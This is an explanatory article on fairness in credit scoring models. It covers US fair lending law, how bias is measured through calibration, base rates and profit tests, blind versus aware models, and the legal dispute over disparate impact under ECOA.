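# Fairness rules for credit scoring models: what the law requires of lenders, how bias is measured, and what correcting it costs

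## How lenders score applicants and which groups the law protects

Credit scoring uses statistical models to estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan. Lenders use the estimates to decide whom to approve and at what price, and governments forbid them to discriminate by race, sex, age and certain other traits. Even when a model has no information about race, a lender using it may still approve one racial group far more often than another, because the groups differ in debts, savings and payment history. Lawmakers, judges and statisticians have devised tests for when such a gap is unfair, but some of the tests contradict one another. A lender that narrows the gap may have to give up some profit or accuracy.

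Before credit scoring, loan officers assessed applicants by hand. According to the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), most national lenders in the United States had adopted statistical scores by the 1970s, and general-purpose scores such as FICO, which lenders buy ready-made, followed in the 1980s. The Board judged that scoring had made credit decisions cheaper, faster and more consistent, but it had little direct evidence of how much scoring itself had widened access to credit.

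### From old loans to a decision

A credit classifier, or scoring model, estimates how likely an applicant is to default, and a cutoff on that estimate determines who is approved. The model is built from the records of earlier borrowers. Commercial models are trade secrets, but for the 2007 report the Board's staff built their own using industry methods and published the steps. They took the credit records of 301,536 anonymous people in June 2003 and again in December 2004. The staff used the earlier records to predict who would fall seriously behind on payments over those 18 months, and the later records to identify those who did.

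Lenders have to define default before they can predict it. The Board's staff counted a borrower as bad if any account ran 90 days or more late or had a comparable failure, such as a repossession. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, a 2026 paper, uses a similar definition, more than 90 days past due, in two example scorecards built from a public data set of 150,000 borrowers. The 90-day cutoff is a convention, and a lender that chose 30 days would be predicting a different event. Under the 90-day cutoff, a borrower who paid 60 days late and then caught up counts as good.

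The Board's staff started with 312 candidate characteristics, such as the number of accounts or the months since the last missed payment, and kept the 19 that best predicted default. They fitted separate formulas for people with few accounts, people with clean records and people with a serious past default.

The classic formula is logistic regression, which multiplies each input x by a weight b, adds the results into a sum, z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …, and converts the sum into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Fitting the model means choosing the weights that make the known outcomes most probable. A newer technique, gradient boosting, adds up many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the trees before it. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that Schmitt (2022) found gradient boosting generally preferable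 to deep learning (large neural networks) on structured credit data.

Suppose a lender earns g on a repaid loan and loses l on a default. A loan with predicted default risk p then earns (1 − p)g − pl on average, which is zero when p = g / (g + l). A lender that cares only about profit approves applicants below that risk and refuses those above it. It can also approve riskier applicants at higher interest, a practice known as risk-based pricing, so the score determines both who gets a loan and what it costs.

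### An example with two groups

Suppose a lender scores 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. It earns 10 on each repaid loan and loses 50 on each default, so it breaks even at a default risk of 10/60, or 16.7%. The model sorts all applicants into three bands, and its estimates of default risk are correct for both groups.

| Band | Default risk | Applicants in A | Applicants in B | Average profit per loan | Decision |
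|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 5% | 600 | 300 | +7 | Approve |
| Middle | 15% | 300 | 400 | +1 | Approve |
| High risk | 40% | 100 | 300 | −14 | Refuse |

The lender approves 900 people from A and 700 from B without looking at group membership. The 900 low-risk loans earn 6,300 and the 700 middle-risk loans earn 700, for a total profit of 7,000. To lend to the high-risk band without a loss, the lender would have to earn about 33 on each repaid loan instead of 10, assuming the higher charges don't cause more borrowers to default.

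These groups are invented, but average scores also differ between real groups. The Federal Reserve Board found that mean scores in 2003, on a scale that ranks the population from 1 to 100, were 54.0 for non-Hispanic whites, 54.8 for Asians, 38.2 for Hispanics and 25.6 for blacks. People under 30 averaged 34.3 and people 62 or older averaged 68.1. Men and women had nearly the same distribution of scores.

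The base rate is the share of a group that repays (or defaults), whatever the model predicts. In the example, 115 of the 1,000 people in A and 195 of the 1,000 in B would default if everyone received a loan, so the default base rates are 11.5% and 19.5%. These rates don't show why the groups differ. Lower wages, smaller family savings or past exclusion from cheap credit could explain B's higher rate.

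A model is calibrated when people with the same predicted risk default at that rate in every group. The example is calibrated by construction, since 15% of the people in the middle band default in both A and B. Real scores can be miscalibrated. The Board found that, at equal scores, black borrowers fell seriously behind on payments more often than the population as a whole, while Asian borrowers and recent immigrants did so less often. The score therefore understated risk for black borrowers and overstated it for the other two groups. The Board could not fully explain the differences because its data lacked wealth and employment history.

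AUC, a measure of ranking, is the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer, with ties counted as half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The three-band model scores 0.73 within each group and 0.75 across all 2,000 applicants. These scores are ordinary; *CredWise* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.711 in 2018 for a gradient-boosting model trained on data from 2007 to 2016. A model with a good AUC can still be poorly calibrated. If the example's model doubled every estimate, to 10%, 30% and 80%, its ranking and AUC would stay the same, but a lender with a 16.7% cutoff would turn away the whole middle band and forgo 700 in profit.

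The two measures can also give a score's designer different incentives, because a score may affect the outcome it predicts. In *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, Duarte and Fonseca (2026) studied a rule that counts several credit inquiries within 14 days as one. Borrowers whose inquiries fell just outside the window had scores about five points lower, though their underlying credit reports were no different. The lower score did not affect default among people with clean records. Among people with earlier serious delinquencies, it raised default over the next two years by 3.2 percentage points, and at least 13% of the link between score and default in this group was self-fulfilling. Duarte and Fonseca show that a designer who wants accurate forecasts has reason to limit such defaults, but one who wants to separate defaulters from repayers does not, because each default caused by the low score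 counts as a successful prediction.

### Refused applicants have no repayment record

A lender learns whether a loan went bad only if it made the loan. In the example, it would see 150 of its 1,600 borrowers default, a rate of 9.4%, but would never learn that the rate for all 2,000 applicants was 15.5%. It would also know the loan outcomes for 90% of group A but only 70% of group B.

Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, ran an experiment that shows how far the borrowers a lender selects can differ from the full pool of applicants. It approved 1,967 applicants at random, including people it would normally have refused. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that 66% of these borrowers defaulted, against 39% of those the company had selected as usual. Testing models only on selected borrowers gave AUC estimates that typically missed the true figure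 by 0.12. Training a model with every refused applicant treated as a defaulter cut its AUC from 0.80 to 0.67. The paper's method, which infers outcomes only for the refused applicants it can classify with confidence, raised AUC from 0.80 to 0.82.

One well-known statistical correction needs a characteristic that predicts repayment but has no bearing on the lender's decision once the other facts are known. Such a characteristic is hard to find because lenders select on whatever predicts repayment. In *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Bücker (2026) searched for one in the files of a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications, and in the 2014 records of Lending Club, an online lender that funded 223,102 of 1.84 million. Neither data set contained a usable one. An earlier analysis of the German data had estimated that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, the odds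 of acceptance were 939 times higher for someone who would repay than for someone who would default. When Bücker reworked it, the plausible range was 1.6 to about 630,000 times, and he does not vouch for the exact limits.

Missing outcomes affect fairness because some groups have more of them than others. A bank that has long refused a group has few repayment records for its members, so its predictions about them are less certain. If it then refuses them out of caution, it continues to collect few records. Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* that lenders should sometimes approve applicants because the model is unsure about them. In their simulations, this narrowed the gaps between groups without reducing the lender's returns. They also note that deliberate randomness creates a legal difficulty because it can give two similar people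 different decisions.

Such a trial could be small. In experiments on three real data sets, Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) found that approving 2–5% of refused applicants was enough to diagnose how badly selection had distorted a lender's records, at almost no cost. In the running example, lending to 5% of the high-risk band means 20 loans and an expected loss of 280, or 4% of profit. Some lenders would not consider that negligible, but the loans would provide their only direct evidence about the people they turn away.

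### Why Congress acted, and whom the statutes cover

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 is one of two federal statutes that prohibit lending discrimination in the United States. It originally barred lenders from denying a home loan or offering worse terms because of race, colour, religion or national origin. Congress added sex in 1974, and disability and familial status in 1988.

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974 in response to lenders' treatment of women. Lenders commonly asked women for a male co-signer, or discounted a wife's income on the assumption that she would soon leave work to have children. Congress declared that credit should be equally available to all creditworthy customers without regard to sex or marital status, and argued that ending such discrimination would strengthen competition among lenders. The original act covered only those two traits, and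 amendments in 1976 added the others it covers today.

| Trait | ECOA | Fair Housing Act |
|---|---|---|
| Race, colour, religion, national origin, sex | Yes | Yes |
| Marital status | Yes | No |
| Age, for anyone old enough to sign a contract | Yes | No |
| Income from public assistance | Yes | No |
| Good-faith use of consumer credit rights | Yes | No |
| Disability ("handicap" in the statute) | No | Yes |
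| Familial status, chiefly having children under 18 at home | No | Yes |

People who share one of these traits form a protected group. The term covers every value of the trait, so men and white applicants have the same protection as women and black applicants.

ECOA covers more kinds of lending than the Fair Housing Act. The U.S. Code's *Scope of prohibition* applies ECOA's ban on discrimination to "any aspect of a credit transaction". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *12 CFR Part 1002* page explains that Regulation B, which implements the Act, applies that phrase to both business and consumer credit, and to everything from the application form and the standards of creditworthiness to debt collection. The Bureau writes Regulation B, and in April 2026 it removed liability for neutral rules with unequal effects from the regulation. The Fair Housing Act covers only housing. Under the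 U.S. Code's *Discrimination in residential real estate-related transactions* (2023), its lending rules apply to loans for buying, building, repairing or maintaining a dwelling, any loan secured on residential property, appraisals, and the purchase of existing loans. A credit card or an unsecured car loan therefore falls under ECOA alone, while a mortgage falls under both laws.

ECOA treats age differently from the other traits. A scoring system may use age as an input if the system is "demonstrably and statistically sound", but age may not count against an elderly applicant, which Regulation B defines as someone aged 62 or over. The Act also entitles every refused applicant to the specific reasons for the refusal, which limits how opaque a model can be. These obligations apply to creditors, who include anyone who regularly extends or arranges credit, according to the text on the Department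 of Justice's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act* page. Companies that only sell scores are not covered, so a lender that buys a score is responsible for how it uses that score.

### Examiners, lawsuits and mortgage data

Rejected applicants can sue under either Act, and the Justice Department can sue a lender over a pattern or practice of discrimination. Unlike most areas of US civil rights law, lending also has examiners. Bank regulators and the CFPB can inspect lenders routinely, even without suspecting wrongdoing, and demand changes before a case reaches court. The agency that enforces job discrimination law relies almost entirely on complaints.

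For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about fair lending in practice. Every interviewee at a covered institution described a dedicated fair lending team, and they said regulators' examinations motivated its work far more than private lawsuits did. One engineer said firms mostly tested their models for race and sex, although the statute lists more characteristics, because examiners had seemed content with that. The interviews predate the April 2026 rule, and Black and colleagues describe supervisory priorities as in flux under the current administration.

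Outsiders depend on data reported under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 (HMDA), which requires lenders to report each mortgage application and loan. Since 1989 the reports have included each applicant's race or ethnicity and sex, which is why most published research on racial gaps in US lending concerns mortgages. For other consumer loans, federal law generally bars lenders from asking about race. Small-business lending has its own reporting rule, but in May 2026 the CFPB dropped prices and reasons for denial from the data that lenders must supply.

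HMDA's public file records applicants' race but not who later defaulted, as the online textbook chapter *Empirical Fairness in Credit Scoring* points out. Credit bureau files contain years of repayment history but do not record race. For its 2007 study, the Federal Reserve Board combined race and repayment data by having the Social Security Administration match its own records to the credit files. The administration agreed partly because the Board is a federal agency.

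## Direct discrimination, proxy variables and models that cannot see group membership

Disparate treatment, which European law calls direct discrimination, means treating an applicant differently because of a protected trait. A lender does this by refusing women, charging black borrowers an extra half a percentage point, or putting sex into a scoring formula. Regulation B, as reproduced on ReadRegs, defines discriminating against an applicant as treating that person less favourably than other applicants. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, lenders may not consider race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, unless another law permits or requires it.

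A lender can have a financial reason to discriminate even if it is not hostile to anyone. In the running example, 11.5% of group A and 19.5% of group B would default if everyone received a loan, and the lender breaks even at a default rate of 16.7%. If it knew only each applicant's group, it would make the most money by approving everyone in A and refusing everyone in B. Economists call this statistical discrimination, which means using a trait to estimate something the lender cannot observe. Gillis (2022), in *The Input Fallacy*, concludes that fair lending law probably prohibits it, and that greater accuracy is no defence. She notes a minority view that ECOA bans only the arbitrary use of protected traits, which would permit an accurate formula. Regulation B explicitly bars lenders from using aggregate statistics, even accurate ones, on how likely a category of people is to have children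 and lose income as a result.

### Postcodes, first names and shopping habits

A proxy variable is an input that carries information about a protected trait without being one itself. The postcode is the standard example because of redlining, the practice of denying credit in mostly minority neighbourhoods. Lawyers usually class redlining as disparate treatment, on the theory that the racial make-up of an area influenced the decision. But a postcode can also predict default for other reasons, such as a local factory closure.

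Under ECOA, whether a lender may use postcodes depends on why it uses them. According to the CFPB's April 2026 final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, a neutral criterion violates the Act only if it works as a proxy "designed or applied with the intention" of helping or harming people because of a protected trait. A lender breaks this rule if it draws its service area to avoid black neighbourhoods, but probably not if it adds postcodes because they improved its forecasts.

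Using first names is harder to defend. They reveal sex well enough that auditors use them to estimate it, and they often hint at age and ethnicity. It is hard to see how else a name could predict repayment, so a model that uses names is in effect scoring those traits. But the lender may not have intended this, since an engineer might have loaded every available field into the software without considering what a name reveals. The CFPB declined to specify what evidence would prove intent and left the question to the courts. A plaintiff could argue that the lender had no other plausible reason to score names, but the outcome is uncertain.

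A third kind of input looks neutral but predicts default only because it tracks race. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 applicants in group B shop at a certain discount chain, but only 200 of the 1,000 in group A do. Within each group, shoppers and non-shoppers default at the same rate, so knowing where someone shops doesn't help predict default once their group is known. Across both groups, however, 17.9% of shoppers would default, against 13.1% of everyone else, because most shoppers belong to B, which has the higher default rate. A lender that knew only where people shopped would refuse the shoppers and approve the rest, lending to 800 people in A and 200 in B.

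A lender that knew each person's group could detect this by comparing shoppers with non-shoppers within each group. In *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2020) propose a statistical test of each input, based on employment discrimination cases, to stop models from systematically penalising protected groups. Real inputs are rarely as clear-cut as the shopping example. Gillis describes two common definitions of a forbidden proxy. One covers any input that correlates highly with a protected trait, which could exclude useful financial data. The other covers inputs that predict little or nothing apart from that correlation. Nobody understands the causes of default well enough to apply this second definition reliably, and even postcodes probably contain some genuine information about risk.

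In 2019, the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed a Fair Housing Act rule that would have let a lender defend an algorithm by showing that none of its inputs was a substitute or close proxy for a protected trait. The department dropped the algorithm provisions from the final rule in 2020.

### When a lender may score age

The CFPB explains that refusing credit based on a scoring system that uses age would be disparate treatment if Congress had not written an exception into ECOA. According to *Credit Scoring Systems Under Reg B*, from the trade site BankersOnline, a system has to meet the regulation's standard of statistical soundness only if it uses age.

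A lender that scores applicants on age must give those aged 62 or over at least as many points for age as the most favoured younger group. A New York Fed (1976) circular on the original proposal gave the example of a lender whose highest age score goes to people between 55 and 60. That lender must give a 65-year-old at least as many points for age, and may give more. Younger adults have no such guaranteed minimum, so a sound scoring system may deduct points from a 25-year-old because of age.

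Some lenders build separate scorecards for different ages. Under the CFPB's official comments, a lender may use one card for people in their twenties and another for everyone else without being treated as scoring the age of older applicants. If it builds a card for a narrow age band that includes older people, it is scoring age and must ensure that age does not count against older applicants as a class.

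The rules are stricter when a loan officer makes the decision or the lender uses a system that does not meet the statistical standard. The lender may then use age only to interpret another fact about the particular applicant. For example, it may ask whether someone close to retirement will have enough income to finish paying a long loan, but it may not refuse the person simply for being 60.

### What remains after a lender deletes the trait

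A blind model does not receive protected traits as inputs, while an aware model does. Even when a trait is removed, the other inputs often contain most of the same information. Gillis tested this on mortgage applications collected by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. She removed age from the data and used the remaining variables to predict whether each applicant was older or younger than the area's median. The AUC was 0.84 for age and 0.90 for marital status, higher than models that predict default usually achieve. The Boston data contain mostly traditional underwriting variables, and Gillis expects newer sources of data to reveal still more about protected traits.

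A model does not necessarily use a trait just because the trait can be inferred from its data. A model trained to predict default learns to use only information that helps with that prediction, so it matters why the trait is predictive. If race predicts default because it correlates with wealth, then race and its proxies add less to the predictions of a lender that has good data on wealth. Age and public assistance income, however, may affect a borrower's future finances directly. For those traits, as the data get richer, the predictions of a model without the trait move closer to those of a model with it, until removing the trait has no effect.

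### The argument for blind models

The case for blindness can be set out in four premises:

1. Two applicants who differ only in race or sex should get the same decision at the same price.
2. A model that does not receive race or sex always gives such applicants the same score.
3. Outsiders can check this from the list of inputs. They cannot check whether a loan officer who met the applicant ignored what was in plain view.
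4. A lender may not use a protected trait merely because it improves the forecast.

If all four hold, lenders should use blind models even when aware models are more accurate. The CFPB also argues that fear of liability for unequal outcomes pushes lenders to balance their results by race, and that the Equal Protection Clause forbids treating similar people differently to do this. A lender avoids this problem if it builds a blind model and does not adjust its results.

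The usual objection concerns what it means for two people to differ only in race. Their credit files may be identical and still indicate different risks. Suppose that, among applicants with a particular file, a share w belongs to group A, and that the true default risks are p_A and p_B. A blind model that fits the data well will predict the average:

p = w·p_A + (1 − w)·p_B

A model without data on group membership predicts the same default risk for all applicants whose other data match, even if the true risk is p_A in group A and p_B in group B. If A makes up a share w of these applicants, the model predicts their average risk, w·p_A + (1 − w)·p_B. This estimate is wrong by (1 − w)(p_B − p_A) for A and by −w(p_B − p_A) for B, so the error is larger for the smaller group. For example, if A makes up 90% of these applicants and the true risks are 10% for A and 14% for B, the model predicts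 10.4% for everyone. It overstates A's risk by 0.4 percentage points and understates B's by 3.6. If the risks were reversed, it would overstate B's risk by 3.6 points.

Gillis gives an example in which hiding race from a credit model hurts a minority. She supposes that ability is equally common in two racial groups and that abler people default less. The lender cannot observe ability, but it knows who went to college. If colleges discriminate against the minority group, many of its able members will have no degree, and a model that cannot see race will rate them as riskier than they are. In her simulation, adding race brought the two groups' predicted risks closer together, because the model could give a missing degree less weight for minority borrowers.

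Including race in a model can also widen a gap between groups. When Gillis added race to a model in her mortgage simulation, it assigned white borrowers a lower risk of default. She concludes that a lender cannot know in advance whether letting a model use group membership will narrow or widen a gap.

### Why comparing default rates can mislead

Approved borrowers in one group can default more often than those in another even when the lender holds both groups to the same standard. In the running example, the lender applies one cutoff to a calibrated score, yet 8.3% of approved borrowers in group A default, against 10.7% in group B. The rates differ because a larger share of B's approved borrowers are in the middle band, where 15% of people default in both groups. An auditor who suspects mispricing and compares only default rates might wrongly conclude that the lender has been more lenient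 with B. An average over everyone below a cutoff does not reveal where the cutoff lies, which statisticians call the problem of inframarginality.

The economist Gary Becker proposed comparing profits instead. A lender that prices each loan for its risk should expect a similar return from every borrower, so average returns should be similar across groups even if default rates differ. If loans to one group are more profitable, the lender has probably charged that group too much for its risk.

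The test works only when prices follow risk. In the example, every repaid loan earns 10, so the average profit per loan is 5.0 in A and 3.6 in B, although nobody is mispriced relative to the score. If the lender instead charges for risk, earning 7.9 on repaid low-risk loans and 14.7 on repaid middle-band loans, the expected profit is 5 on every approved loan and therefore in both groups. If the true default risk in B's middle band were then 20% instead of 15%, B's average profit would fall to just over 3, and an auditor would see the mistake.

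### An audit of 79,251 personal loans

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to a large US online lending platform where software made every approval and pricing decision. The company supplied the repayment records of 79,251 unsecured three-year loans made in 2019, along with all the variables its risk model used. The company did not record race or sex, so it estimated race with BISG, a method based on surname and address, and sex from first names. The researchers measured profit as the annual internal rate of return, the interest rate at which the discounted value of all repayments equals the amount lent.

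| Group | Share of loans | Default rate | Average APR | Annual return to lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 48.0% | 10.7% | 19.4% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Hispanic | 18.9% | 12.4% | 20.3% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Asian | 6.1% | 10.6% | 19.1% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Black | 10.4% | 13.4% | 20.2% | 7.7% |
| Women | 39.6% | 10.5% | 19.6% | 9.1% |
| Men | 43.4% | 11.8% | 19.7% | 8.3% |

APR, the annual percentage rate, is the yearly cost of the loan to the borrower. For the white, Hispanic and Asian groups, the table gives a range containing all three returns. Black borrowers paid about the same price as Hispanic borrowers but defaulted more often. Women paid about the same price as men but defaulted less often. Relative to their risk, black borrowers and men paid too little on average and women paid too much. Black borrowers still paid more in absolute terms than white borrowers.

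Coots and colleagues tested two of the other possible explanations for the profit gaps. The first was that a cautious lender may want a higher return on riskier loans, which would produce gaps without any mispricing. This platform did set higher targets for riskier loans, but its average targets for black borrowers and men were among the highest, so caution should have made those loans more profitable. The second was that black borrowers and men were better at shopping around and accepted only good offers. To test this, Coots and colleagues used data on 125,345 later applications to estimate what the lender would have earned had every approved applicant taken the loan first requested, and the gaps remained. This test involves some guesswork because it relies on predicted returns for loans that many applicants turned down.

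The auditors then looked for errors in the risk estimates. The platform withheld its own risk score, so they trained a blind gradient-boosting model on the same variables as a substitute. It was well calibrated for white, Asian and Hispanic borrowers and for men, but it clearly understated the risk of black borrowers and slightly overstated that of women. The platform's actual prices followed the same pattern. Among people charged the same APR, black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men.

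An aware model, which also received the estimates of race and sex, was well calibrated for every group. Its AUC was 0.667, against 0.665 for the blind model, a difference well within the margin of error. A lender that compared the models only on how well they ranked borrowers would have had almost no reason to prefer either, yet they would have treated some groups quite differently. Under the aware model, approval rates would have fallen by about 3 percentage points for black borrowers and 0.5 for men. They would have risen by about 1 point for the other racial groups and 1.5 for women. Average APRs would have risen by 0.8 points for black borrowers and 0.3 for men, and barely changed for everyone else.

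Correcting the model would therefore have helped women and hurt black borrowers, so the audit gives no general reason to think that blindness harms disadvantaged groups. It shows that blindness can help one group and harm another without anyone choosing that result. Coots and colleagues regard the aware model as illegal under current law and present its effects only as an illustration. They also argue that the profit gaps could themselves break fair lending law as unjustified disparities, but they wrote before the CFPB removed liability for such disparities from Regulation B.

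The cause of the miscalibration is unknown. Coots and colleagues suggest, as one possibility among many, that groups may differ in ways no credit file records, such as whether relatives can help when money is short. A lender could look for new variables that close the gap, but it is not clear which ones would, or whether anyone could collect them.

The results come from a single lender, and the mispricing could go in a different direction at other lenders. Errors in the estimates of race may have made the racial gaps look smaller than they are. The audit also covers only pricing. If a lender turned away minority applicants at random and priced the remaining loans correctly, profits would be equal across groups and the test would not detect the discrimination. The loans ran for three years from 2019, so many of the repayments fell during the pandemic, when defaults may have followed an unusual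 pattern.

### Taking gender out of a fintech model

Other evidence suggests that models that cannot see gender can disadvantage women. Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, simulated different legal regimes using public data from an international online lender. The data covered more than 300,000 borrowers, according to *AI Bias*, a summary by Smith School of Business, part of the university where two of the researchers worked. US law bars lenders from collecting or using gender for non-mortgage credit. The researchers took EU law to allow lenders to collect gender but not to use it in training a model on individuals, and Singapore's law to allow both.

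Excluding gender from credit scoring models substantially increased discrimination against women and slightly reduced profit. In one simulation, allowing models to use gender cut women's rejection rates by 30 to 50% and left men's unchanged. Women in these data were better credit risks than men with otherwise similar characteristics, but men often had stronger records in areas such as work experience. A model that excludes gender lowers a woman's score for her shorter work history without raising it to reflect women's lower risk.

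The mechanism depended on the type of model. In logistic regression it was omitted-variable bias, in which the remaining inputs absorb part of gender's effect and get the wrong weights. In machine learning, removing gender also changed which other variables the training procedure built and kept. An input that is useful only in combination with gender can drop out too. Even so, the machine learning models discriminated less than logistic regression and were more profitable.

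Kelley and colleagues also tried using gender only while building the model. They rebalanced the training data so that men no longer dominated it, and they took gender into account when choosing the model's settings. Both steps reduced discrimination but lowered accuracy and profit by varying amounts. Estimating each applicant's gender reduced discrimination further, with almost no loss of accuracy and slightly more profit. These are simulations on one data set, so the size of the effects may not carry over to other lenders. But the direction of the effects agrees with the Coots audit, in which women were also worse off under a model that could not take their lower risk into account.

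### Regulating inputs or outcomes

Gillis uses the term "input fallacy" for the belief that a regulator can make an algorithm fair by controlling its inputs. The traditional legal test is whether a protected trait caused a decision. Machine learning combines many correlated variables to improve a forecast, and she argues that inspecting the inputs cannot show which of them act as proxies for race or sex. Removing obvious proxies such as postcode doesn't solve this, because the remaining variables can identify a group more accurately than postcode does.

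A stricter rule would limit lenders to a list of approved inputs. Gillis thinks this would reduce accuracy and could entrench existing disadvantages. For example, traditional credit scores count mortgage payments but often ignore rent, and minority households are more likely to be tenants. A list restricted to traditional variables would exclude the rent records that might show that those tenants pay reliably. *Big Data and Discrimination* (Gillis and Spiess, 2019) likewise reports, from a simulation based on real mortgage data, that restricting inputs could have little effect on disparities and could even widen price gaps.

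One proposed compromise is to train the model with the protected trait, then give every applicant the same value for it when scoring them. In theory, including the trait in training separates its effect from those of other variables, so they do not act as proxies for it, and using the same value for everyone keeps an applicant's race or sex from affecting the score. Gillis (2024), in *Orthogonalizing Inputs*, found this unreliable for machine learning. When many inputs are correlated, models trained for the same task can rely on different ones and produce meaningfully different disparities, even when every applicant has the same value for the trait.

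She proposes instead that regulators test a model's outcomes empirically, including for disparate treatment, where the law has historically avoided looking at disparities. This would catch errors like the overpricing of women in the Coots audit, which regulators could not find by reviewing a list of inputs. Regulators would also have to decide which differences in outcome are acceptable, a decision they can avoid if they only ban inputs. Federal credit regulation has since moved in the opposite direction. Under the 2026 rule, a lender whose model cannot see group membership but misprices a group has not violated ECOA unless the lender intended to discriminate.

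## Disparate impact in United States law and the dispute over whether credit law covers it

A neutral rule has a disparate impact when it harms a protected group more than others without sufficient justification, whatever the lender's motives. From 1977 until 2026, federal regulators recognised liability for disparate impact under ECOA for every form of credit. The CFPB rejected that liability in a rule issued in April 2026 and in force since 21 July. It still applies to home loans under the Fair Housing Act, and some states impose it under their own laws. Whether a lender may use a neutral model with very unequal results therefore depends on the kind of loan, the state and what the courts decide about ECOA.

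### The three-step test

A disparate-impact case has three steps:

1. The person suing identifies a specific policy and shows that it causes a disparity, meaning that a protected group fares worse than others.
2. The lender shows that the policy serves a legitimate business need.
3. The person suing can still win by showing that another policy would meet the same need with a smaller disparity. Lawyers call this a less discriminatory alternative.

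Until 2026, the CFPB's official comments on Regulation B combined the last two steps. Under the comments, a neutral practice with a disproportionate effect could break the law unless it met "a legitimate business need that cannot reasonably be achieved as well" by means with less unequal effects. The comments gave the example of a minimum income for an overdraft, which may exclude more women than men. A lender could probably keep that rule if income predicted repayment for that kind of credit.

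The lender that knows only where its applicants shop would have more trouble. A refused applicant from group B could blame the shopping rule for the gap in approvals, 800 people in A but only 200 in B. The lender would reply that the shoppers' default rate is above its break-even rate. The applicant could then propose the three-band score, which approves 900 people in A and 700 in B and earns the lender 7,000 instead of 2,140. The lender would probably lose at this third step, even though it did not mean to harm group B.

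The three-band score also approves B less often than A. Anyone who challenged it would have to find a model that worked about as well for the lender with a smaller gap in approval rates. If no such model existed, the lender would win and the gap would remain.

### Griggs and Inclusive Communities

The Supreme Court established the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), an employment case. Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, had openly kept black workers in its lowest-paid department. When the Civil Rights Act of 1964 took effect, the company began to require a high school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for its better jobs. In 1960, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of black men. White employees hired before these requirements were doing the same jobs well without meeting them. The Court held unanimously that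 Title VII, the employment part of the Act, barred such requirements unless they related to job performance, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), it added that workers could still win against a job-related requirement by showing that another selection method would serve the employer as well.

In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), a Dallas non-profit argued that the state approved too many tax credits for low-income housing in mostly black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, but it set limits. The main limit, as Georgetown Law's *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* describes it, is that plaintiffs must show a strong causal connection between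 the policy and the unequal effect. Statistics showing a disparity are not enough, as NMHC, a trade group for apartment owners, pointed out after the ruling. The Court also wanted defendants to have room to explain the interests behind their policies, and it warned judges against remedies that impose racial targets. When the case returned to the trial court, the judge dismissed it because the non-profit had not identified a specific policy that caused the disparity.

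The causation requirement is hard to apply to credit models. In the running example, more members of B are in the high-risk band before they apply. The lender could argue that its score only records a difference that the lender did not create. An applicant would answer that the lender's choice of inputs and cutoff turned a difference in risk into a difference in approvals. If a model combines several hundred correlated inputs, it is also unclear whether the "specific policy" is one input or the whole model.

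### Whether the words of ECOA cover effects

ECOA makes it unlawful to discriminate against an applicant "on the basis of" race, sex and most of the other traits it protects. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this wording covers disparate impact. Both sides start from the test in *Inclusive Communities*, under which a discrimination statute covers disparate impact if its text refers to the consequences of actions, not just motives, and that reading fits the statute's purpose.

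The CFPB argues that ECOA fails the first part. The Fair Housing Act makes it illegal to refuse to sell or rent a home, or to "otherwise make unavailable" a home, because of race. Someone can make a home unavailable without meaning to, so the phrase concerns effects. A federal law on age discrimination similarly prohibits certain acts by employers that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status. ECOA contains no comparable phrase. The CFPB compares ECOA to a different clause of the age law, a plain ban on discriminating because of age, which the justices in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005) agreed does not cover disparate impact.

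Opponents reply, in the National Association of Consumer Advocates' *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act Regulation B Proposed Rule* (2025), that "on the basis of" itself refers to effects. In *Griggs*, the Court condemned barriers that "operate invidiously to discriminate on the basis of" race, and Congress used the same words in ECOA three years later. Opponents also note that ECOA uses "because" instead when it bans discrimination over public assistance income or the use of consumer rights. If Congress chose different words deliberately, "on the basis of" may have a wider meaning. The CFPB attributes the change to grammar, since "on the basis of" would fit awkwardly into those clauses. It adds that the Court in *Griggs* used "because of" and "on the basis of" with no apparent distinction. The two sides' arguments about the phrase are about equally strong. In ordinary English, "on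 the basis of race" describes a reason for a decision, but shortly before ECOA the Court had used those words about a rule whose effects were the problem.

Opponents can make a stronger argument from the Fair Housing Act's lending provision. It forbids lenders to discriminate because of race and other traits in making home loans available or setting their terms. Like ECOA's ban, it has no phrase about effects, yet the Court held in *Inclusive Communities* that it covers disparate impact. Few provisions the Court has interpreted are as close to ECOA in wording and subject.

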